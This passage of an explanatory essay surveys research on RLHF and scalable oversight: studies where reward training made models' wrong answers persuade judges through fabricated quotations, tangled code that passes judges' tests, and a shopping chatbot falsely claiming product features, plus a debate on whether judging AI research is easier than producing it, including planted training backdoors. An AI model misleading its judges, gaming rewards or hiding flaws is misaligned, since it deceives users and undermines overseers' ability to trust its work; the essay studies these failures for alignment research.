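| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it doesn't reflect changes in which problems it could solve. Correctness barely changed. It fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the experiment to illustrate how a flawed reward can push a policy into a different style.

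These figures also reveal where the extra approvals went. Approving a wrong answer adds to both approval and errors, while approving a right one adds to approval and removes an error. Therefore

change in wrong answers approved = (change in approval + change in errors − change in correctness) / 2.

For the general reward model, this gives (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3. Out of every 100 answers, judges approved 9.4 more than before, and almost all of the increase was in wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, judges ended up less accurate than coin flips, and if correctness stayed the same, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones.

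The judges put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and on programs they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Most of the judges made more errors after training (between 71% and 90%, depending on the reward), so the effect didn't come from a few gullible people.

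### What changed in the wrong answers

One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals. Before training, the model produced a vague paragraph for the wrong answer, about how publishers might spend their savings. After training, it supported the same answer with what looked like quotations from the passage, which named economists and gave figures for the gains to the British and American economies. Wen and colleagues report that this evidence was fabricated. A judge agreed with the answer and said the statistics were the reason.

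Other arguments quoted real sentences that didn't support the conclusion, so even a judge who looked them up could be fooled. The arguments also became more consistent. The earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch.

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a judge wrote. Afterward, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the judge's tests. In one case the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, yet only the trained model's program passed every test its judge tried. It was also harder to read, with nested loops and no separate functions, so the judge could not find the mistake by following the logic. The trained model's wrong programs were generally more tangled and had fewer of the mistakes that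 judges looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

### Why nobody has to intend it

Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry. They didn't instruct the models to mislead or train them on examples of deception. Training on approval reinforces whatever raises approval, and a model can raise it either by being right more often or by making its answers easier to accept whether or not they are right.

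When judges are weak, a policy gains little approval by being right more often. Suppose half of its answers are right, and judges accept 55% of the right ones and 41% of the wrong ones. If the policy turns one answer in ten from wrong to right, approval rises by only 0.1 × (55 − 41) = 1.4 percentage points. If it instead makes its wrong answers convincing enough that judges accept 65% of them, approval rises by 0.5 × (65 − 41) = 12 points. With careful judges who accept 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, correcting one answer in ten would raise approval by 9 points, and trying to make wrong answers more convincing would gain much less.

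The over-optimized summaries of 2020 exploited flaws in a reward model, but any reader could see that they were bad. The wrong answers here received high rewards and also convinced the judges. The policy was never trained on the judges' verdicts, so it learned from the reward alone to produce wrong answers that also convinced people. This is more dangerous because developers who check a few outputs may be fooled too.

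In a control experiment, the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. On the question-answering task, judges more often said they were unsure, because this training had not improved the arguments. This supports the explanation that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made wrong answers more persuasive.

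The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a network's internal activity as input. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed code when a trigger appeared, and their probe detected that code with a score of 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. A similar probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A detector that works on deliberately trained misbehavior may therefore miss unintended errors.

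A related failure is sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users when it shouldn't. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyzes when preference data make the reward favor agreement, and studies a way to counter this.

### Assertive answers hide their errors

A much simpler change can also make errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers, who were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked errors. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The table shows the share of outputs in which each group found a false statement, or a misrepresentation of material in the prompt.

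| Tone | False: crowd workers | False: researchers | Misrepresents prompt: crowd workers | Misrepresents prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

As the tone became more assertive, crowd workers reported fewer errors and the researchers found more. In assertive outputs, crowd workers flagged false statements less than a tenth as often as the researchers did. The researchers checked at most about 60 outputs in each tone, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only a couple of outputs and could be chance. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. But neither the small sample nor the difference in length explains why crowd workers missed so many more errors when the tone was assertive.

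They could look things up, but they had little reason to take their time. They earned £0.60 for checking two outputs, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes per pair. They also seem to have let their general impression of a response affect their judgments. When Hosking and colleagues showed them a response to a different prompt, they marked it as less factual as well as irrelevant, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false.

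Overall ratings have the same weakness. A separate group of raters scored outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, while false statements and misrepresentations lowered it much less. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though good answers may simply sound more confident. Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which had been through RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality scores, but this comparison is only suggestive because the models differed in many other ways. Cohere's Command 52B was the least assertive model for its quality, so an answer doesn't need a confident tone to get a good rating.

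### What the 2024 models could see

Three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens. It would take about 20 minutes at the pace of the labelers in OpenAI's book project, who spent 2.5 minutes on about 600 tokens. Even before RLHF, the judges were wrong over 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Wen and colleagues point out that much real feedback comes from untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on it. But they didn't test longer time limits or judges with different levels of skill, so we don't know how much of the effect would remain with more careful judging.

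A more damaging objection is that the training left out most of the text. Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment, planning to build on it, and found that their trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The cause was in the code, which cut each passage to under 500 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Some cutting was necessary because Llama 2 can read at most 4,096 tokens at a time, but far more than 500 would have fitted. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer held enough information to settle the question. The reward models scored each answer from only the question, the two options and the argument, so they could not check it against the passage.

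The policy had little chance of learning to give correct answers in this setup, though it could learn to make its answers sound correct. The original researchers replied that they had restricted the information deliberately, since a hurried person can't check a long text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that the human judges in the earlier work on which the 2024 study was modeled had aids such as verified quotations, and that a company would treat the cuts as serious bugs. The 2024 paper describes its method as a standard pipeline and doesn't mention shortening the passages, although an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the passages. The critics are right that this is a poor test of ordinary RLHF, and it is closer to a test of judging book summaries without the book.

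They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which they also had reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so having the full text mattered for learning to answer correctly.

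Their test doesn't support the further claim in their summary that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell. The fall in accuracy had already disappeared with the newer model and prompts, before they restored the text. The original fall was also less than two points.

They didn't repeat the human study either, so nobody knows whether people would accept a larger share of the improved model's wrong answers. Even if people did, they might accept fewer wrong answers in total. Before the original training, about half of the answers were wrong and judges accepted 46.7% of those, which is about 23 accepted errors per 100 answers. If 28% of the improved model's answers were wrong and judges accepted 70% of those, there would be about 20.

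This criticism applies less to the programming result, since its judges could run the code. But the training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read. Nobody has rerun the experiment without those limits. With only ten judges, the increase in their error rates was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

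### A model that had the facts

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar divergence when the policy had the information it needed. A shopping chatbot could see a table of three products' features and prices, while the customer had to ask about them. Another language model played the customer and rated the chatbot at the end of each conversation. The researchers scored the actual result as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product without the feature the customer needed, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on whether a cheaper one would have done.

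As training went on, the customers became more satisfied while their actual results got worse. With Llama 2, the average result ended below zero, so the customers would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, the customer needed a screen with 8K resolution, and the chatbot claimed that two of the products had it when none did. A policy that has the facts can therefore learn to mislead a judge who lacks them when giving the rating. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in real products, but they doubt that the 2024 experiment reveals much about training on feedback from hired annotators.

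Liang and colleagues delayed the judge's rating. After the customer chooses, a model simulates what happens next, such as whether the screen turns out to be 8K, and the judge rates the conversation knowing the result. The simulation doesn't use the conversation, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by making false claims. Satisfaction and actual results then rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that no product had 8K. In a study with human participants, this method also gave better results and higher satisfaction than ordinary RLHF. The method requires an outcome to simulate. For a summary of a novel, the equivalent would be finding out what the book says, which again requires reading it.

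*Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same kind of shopping task to measure which misleading habits hurt customers most. Before RLHF, paltering (using true statements selectively to create a false impression) did about as much harm as unverified claims. Training made paltering more harmful and vague wording less so. A labeler who checks each statement against the source can catch an invented feature but would miss paltering, because each statement is true.

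## The argument over whether judging stays easier on harder tasks

In nearly all of these experiments, somebody could check who was right by opening the book, running the tests or looking up the product. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team when it trained models to write critiques, wants to use similar methods where nobody has the answers. He proposes that AI systems do most alignment research while people judge the results. In 2018 he and his co-authors assumed that judging is easier than producing, and the plan depends on this being true even for work that experts disagree about. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, expects such research to contain serious flaws that its judges never notice.

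### From football to peer review

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) calls it a very general principle that judging work is easier than doing it, and gives examples from many fields. Football fans who could never play professionally can tell which team is ahead, and the sport would have no audience if they couldn't follow it. Someone who can't build a smartphone can still compare two of them. Companies spend far less time assessing their employees than the employees spend working. If those assessments were worthless, companies that put little effort into them should be outcompeting the rest.

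Most of these examples come from areas where people have already arranged for judging to be easy. People don't keep a sport going if spectators can't tell who is winning. Wentworth makes the same point about paid work in the discussion under his post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, where he says people tend to outsource jobs whose results they can check. The examples are therefore weak evidence about jobs nobody has managed to outsource.

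Peer review is closer to the hard tasks at issue. Leike estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet two committees that judged the same papers agreed on 77% of the decisions to accept or reject.

The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because NeurIPS rejects most papers. If each committee accepts a quarter of them, two committees deciding at random would agree 62.5% of the time. At 77% agreement, each committee would still reject nearly half of the papers that the other accepts. Twelve hours of reading does produce a real signal, but agreement shows only that the reviewers share a standard. Leike limits his conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

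He also argues that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, people would be in trouble even without AI. Whoever solved the problem could not convince anyone else, so every developer would have to solve it alone. This is a reason to hope that judging is easier, but it isn't evidence that it is. People can also make the opposite mistake of adopting a bad proposal because they find the argument for it convincing.

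### Signatures, encryption and code that nobody may run

Leike accepts that there are exceptions to the principle that judging work is easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. Anyone with the right software can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a block of scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from February 2023, he argued that what matters is whether the exceptions include the tasks we care about, and he claimed that they don't include academic research, or alignment research in particular.

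Someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round. Only the holder of a secret key can produce one, but anyone can verify it. So how hard it is to judge who signed a document depends on what information the judge has. The same should apply to research, where a reviewer with the data and code can catch errors that can't be seen from the paper alone.

Leike's 2022 post also contains two caveats more worrying than his exceptions. A malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a new AI model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who didn't know this trick would approve the training code. Reviewers might also have to judge a program without running it, because running it could do harm. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

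Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* uses software as an example of the opposite. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but people can quickly check whether it works. Both claims can be true, because checking that a site does what it should is different from checking that it does nothing else.

### Flaws that all the products share

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, draws the opposite lesson from shopping. He predicts that if he researched his keyboard, carpet, refrigerator or water bottle in depth, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't notice those flaws when he bought the product, so the manufacturer had no incentive to remove them. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to have the same problem, because they don't know what to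 look for.

This is a prediction, and Wentworth says testing it would be possible but very costly. One commenter said that learning more about popular products had instead mostly revealed clever features the commenter hadn't appreciated.

Another commenter objected that Wentworth had argued against the claim that judging is easy, when Leike's side claims that judging is easier than producing. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator, the commenter argued, counts against Leike's side only if building a better refrigerator would take less effort than finding the flaw. Wentworth replied that, where AI could be catastrophic, a single property that people can't verify is enough to rule out delegation if their survival depends on it.

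Wentworth has the stronger argument. "Easier than doing it yourself" compares judging only with the judge's own ability to do the task. A person may find it easier to judge a proof than to write one and still be hopeless at both, while the system that writes the proof is far better at mathematics. Training needs a judge who is accurate enough to assess that system's work.

The two shopping examples also concern different kinds of flaw. Comparing two phones shows where they differ, but if every phone on the market has the same unnoticed defect, no comparison will count against it. RLHF has the same limit, as with the two wedding-dress summaries that both left out the missing mother. Suppose each summary's score is its quality on everything else, q, minus a penalty f for some flaw. If both summaries have the flaw, the difference in scores is

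(q_A − f) − (q_B − f) = q_A − q_B.

When both outputs have the same flaw, the penalty for it cancels, so the labeler's choice provides no information about the flaw, even if the labeler can see it. Comparisons can discourage a flaw only when one output has it and the other doesn't. If a share p of a model's outputs has the flaw, this happens in 2p(1 − p) of random pairs. That is half of the pairs when p is 50% but only about 2% when p is 99%, so comparisons can hardly correct a flaw that nearly all of the model's outputs have. Asking labelers to list flaws avoids this problem if they know what to look for.

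### Work that only looks good

Wentworth had made a related objection in 2022, in an online exchange with Leike and Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip paper. Wentworth argued that if developers select research that looks promising to reviewers, they will also select research that fools reviewers. When this is the main danger, in his view, judging research is no longer easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues later found a small-scale case of this, in which approval rose after training while correctness barely changed.

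He supported the objection with a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page proposals that would look good to a given reviewer, only a tiny fraction would be good, because being good is an additional, demanding condition. Another participant gave an example in which 2^200 proposals look promising and 2^100 of them are correct, so a random choice among the promising ones has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct.

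Christiano answered that, by the same count, human researchers should also do badly, because their proposals have to look good to reviewers too. They do better than that because they don't choose at random from all the persuasive proposals. Wentworth thought AI differs here, because people can examine their own reasoning as they write and let others follow it, while an AI could more easily present a plausible line of reasoning that it had never used.

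Christiano's view was between the other two, as he thought the gap depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, he thought, recognizing a good idea is far easier than having one. In some other fields, judging is not much easier, because everything rests on complicated judgments. He placed alignment research somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches. Wentworth replied that judging is easy where a field has precise definitions of what it studies, and that alignment research still lacks them. Christiano thought that good definitions are also easier to recognize than to invent.

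In the same exchange, Leike distinguished a strong version of his claim from a weaker one. The strong version, which he considered unlikely to be true, is that people without help can avoid approving any bad proposals. Rejecting good ones matters less, because a computer can produce more. The weaker version is that people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at writing them.

An example shows how demanding the strong version is. Suppose that one proposal in ten is sound, and that a reviewer approves half of the sound proposals and 5% of the unsound ones. Then 47% of the approved proposals are unsound. To get that down to 1%, the reviewer could approve only about one unsound proposal in 1,800.

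### Whether errors leave traces

Wentworth's *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample from computer science. Anyone who can program can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it will stop.

Christiano replied that judges don't have to rule on every possible program. If they can't tell whether a program will stop, they can send it back and ask for a clearer one. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post explained that judges need this option because writers can stay within methods they understand, while judges have to deal with whatever people submit. Many websites solve the problem by letting users format comments with a few simple symbols instead of HTML, the language of web pages, because it is hard to check that arbitrary HTML is harmless.

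A judge who sends unclear work back can still be fooled by work that seems clear but is wrong. Christiano thinks that people could almost always confirm such an error once someone pointed it out. He looked at entries in the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write malicious code that looks harmless, and thought that even laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation. He asked for examples of security holes that are hard to confirm even with an explanation.

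Wentworth answered that people would struggle to recognize such examples, so not having seen any is very weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano suggested looking for intermediate cases that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. This is a good reply, because if errors that nobody can confirm were common, errors that take a hundred hours to confirm should be common too.

Summaries of novels contain some of these intermediate cases. One summary in Kim and colleagues' study invented a confrontation with a thief. If a critic objects to that scene, a judge who hasn't read the book may need more than 12 hours to confirm the error. The judge could avoid that by requiring a page reference for every event. But a page reference can't settle a more general claim, such as that a character gradually loses faith in her friends.

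Another participant argued that even if people can confirm every error an AI points out, they still need a reason to believe it when it reports that there are no more.

### What the analogy with P and NP assumes

Leike's first example is that most computer scientists believe P and NP are different. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. In 3-SAT, the logic puzzle that Saunders and colleagues used, the certificate is a list of true and false values that satisfies every condition. If P and NP are different, some problems have certificates that a program can check quickly, but no program can solve those problems quickly.

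Easy checking is therefore part of the definition of NP. In Wentworth's words, "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". The analogy to NP can't show that judging is easy for a task without such a check.

The definition also requires a fixed checking program that is always right. Such a program rejects every wrong answer, no matter how many someone submits or how cleverly they choose them. Human judges make mistakes. A judge who approves one wrong answer in 1,000 has a 63% chance of approving at least one if a system submits 1,000 independent wrong answers. Some judges fail even at simple checks. Wei calls checking a sudoku solution trivial, but most of the models that Song and colleagues tested could not do it reliably.

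A reader judging a summary of a novel has no fixed, quick and correct procedure to follow. Different readers want different things from a summary, reading the novel takes more than a working day, and even careful readers make mistakes. A quotation can prove that an event happens in the book, but no quotation can prove that a summary leaves out nothing important, because that is a claim about every page. Showing that a summary does omit something important is easier, because a critic can cite the page it should have mentioned, provided the critic finds that page.

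Wentworth gives a still harder case in the 2024 discussion, in which an AI hands him a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him. He couldn't check it, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to know whether the proof makes correct assumptions about them. A commenter replied that complexity theory doesn't apply here, since nobody has stated the choice of a refrigerator as a mathematical problem. Nobody has stated the choice of the best summary as a mathematical problem either.

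### Proofs with and without a machine check

Mathematics was Christiano's clearest example of a wide gap, but even there the gap depends on how someone writes the proof. In 2022, Leike gave a theorem-proving system as an example of an AI that would be both useful and fairly safe, because a program could check each of its proofs. Mathematicians can already write such proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

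A Lean proof very nearly meets the conditions in the definition of NP. The checking program is fixed, quick and highly reliable, and an AI gains nothing by making an argument sound convincing. But a person still has to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one people wanted to prove.

Without a Lean proof, a specialist has to read the argument, which may still be much easier than discovering it. But if refereeing a manuscript takes a week, a hundred manuscripts will occupy one specialist for about two years, and an AI could write many more in that time. Reading is also less reliable than checking a proof in Lean, because a long proof can fail at a single step that looks routine. How much easier judging is than writing therefore depends on the form of the work as well as the field.

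### Research that people can judge only by thinking about it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses which parts of alignment research have good checks in the fifth essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He describes several ways evaluation can fail even if the AI isn't plotting against anyone. Judges may approve work because it appeals to their biases. The AI may cheat on the evaluation, for example by bypassing the tests for a program. Judges may also not know how to assess the work, which is less dangerous because they know not to rely on it.

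Carlsmith divides research into three broad kinds, according to how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a number | Measurement | Making a model cheat less often |
| Ordinary science | Experiments, predictions and formal proofs | Testing ways to help human judges |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Developing overall safety strategies |

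He is fairly optimistic about ordinary science, because scientists have a good record of telling sound results from unsound ones. He is more worried about conceptual research. In philosophy, politics and predictions about the distant future, people argue for generations without settling much, and alignment researchers still disagree about which of their own work is good. One explanation for Christiano's middle position is therefore that judging is easier where an experiment or a proof can settle an argument.

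The record of science is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. Scientists often needed years of further experiments to judge an idea, while training an AI requires many quick judgments. Carlsmith himself notes that most scientists never had to guard against colleagues sabotaging the research.

He also separates judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. Readers who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and how. Researchers often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get things right, which makes the colleague's work easier to trust. They may have much less such evidence about an AI. To get it, they could study how the AI behaves on tasks they can check, or examine its internals, and then decide how far to trust it on ones they can't.

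Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first. People could then use the extra labor from automation to test methods for judging conceptual work. This order is sensible, but it depends on whether experiments on tasks that are easy to check can show which methods will work on tasks that are hard to check.

### Whether help for the judge keeps up

Leike expects AI to help the judges as well as do the research. In the 2023 talk, he described a series of levels. People can judge level-one tasks reliably by themselves. A model trained only on those tasks then helps them judge level-two tasks. For example, people may not be able to judge a large program reliably, but they can check each bug a level-one model points out. A model trained at level two helps with level three, and so on. Leike pointed out that this works only if people know which level a task belongs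 to. A system that can detect when a task is beyond its judges could do anything on that task.

The experiments so far don't show whether this help will improve as fast as the systems people have to judge. Saunders and colleagues found that models' critiques improved faster than their answers became harder to critique, but the researchers had not trained the models to win approval. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summed up the later test of whether critics help people pick the correct program as "a resounding 'maybe'".

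The same talk described an experiment in which a small model played the part of the human judge. The researchers trained the small model on half of their data, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model did clearly better than the small one on various language tasks, but only slightly better at predicting which answers people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will stop working once models are more capable than their human judges. He cautioned that people are not small models, and that they could usually still tell good answers from bad ones.

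Another experiment in the talk trained a model to write solutions that were easier to judge. One model solved grade-school math problems and tried to convince a small model that its solutions were right. Another tried to convince the small model that wrong solutions were right, while the small model learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with only 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and faster. When the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its solutions. This is good evidence that training can widen or narrow the evaluation–generation gap on the same task.

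But the model trained for checkable solutions solved far fewer problems than Leike thought it could have. He blamed the requirement that it do all its thinking in the solution it showed the judge. His team had not yet tried the obvious fix, which was to let the model think first and then write a clear version.
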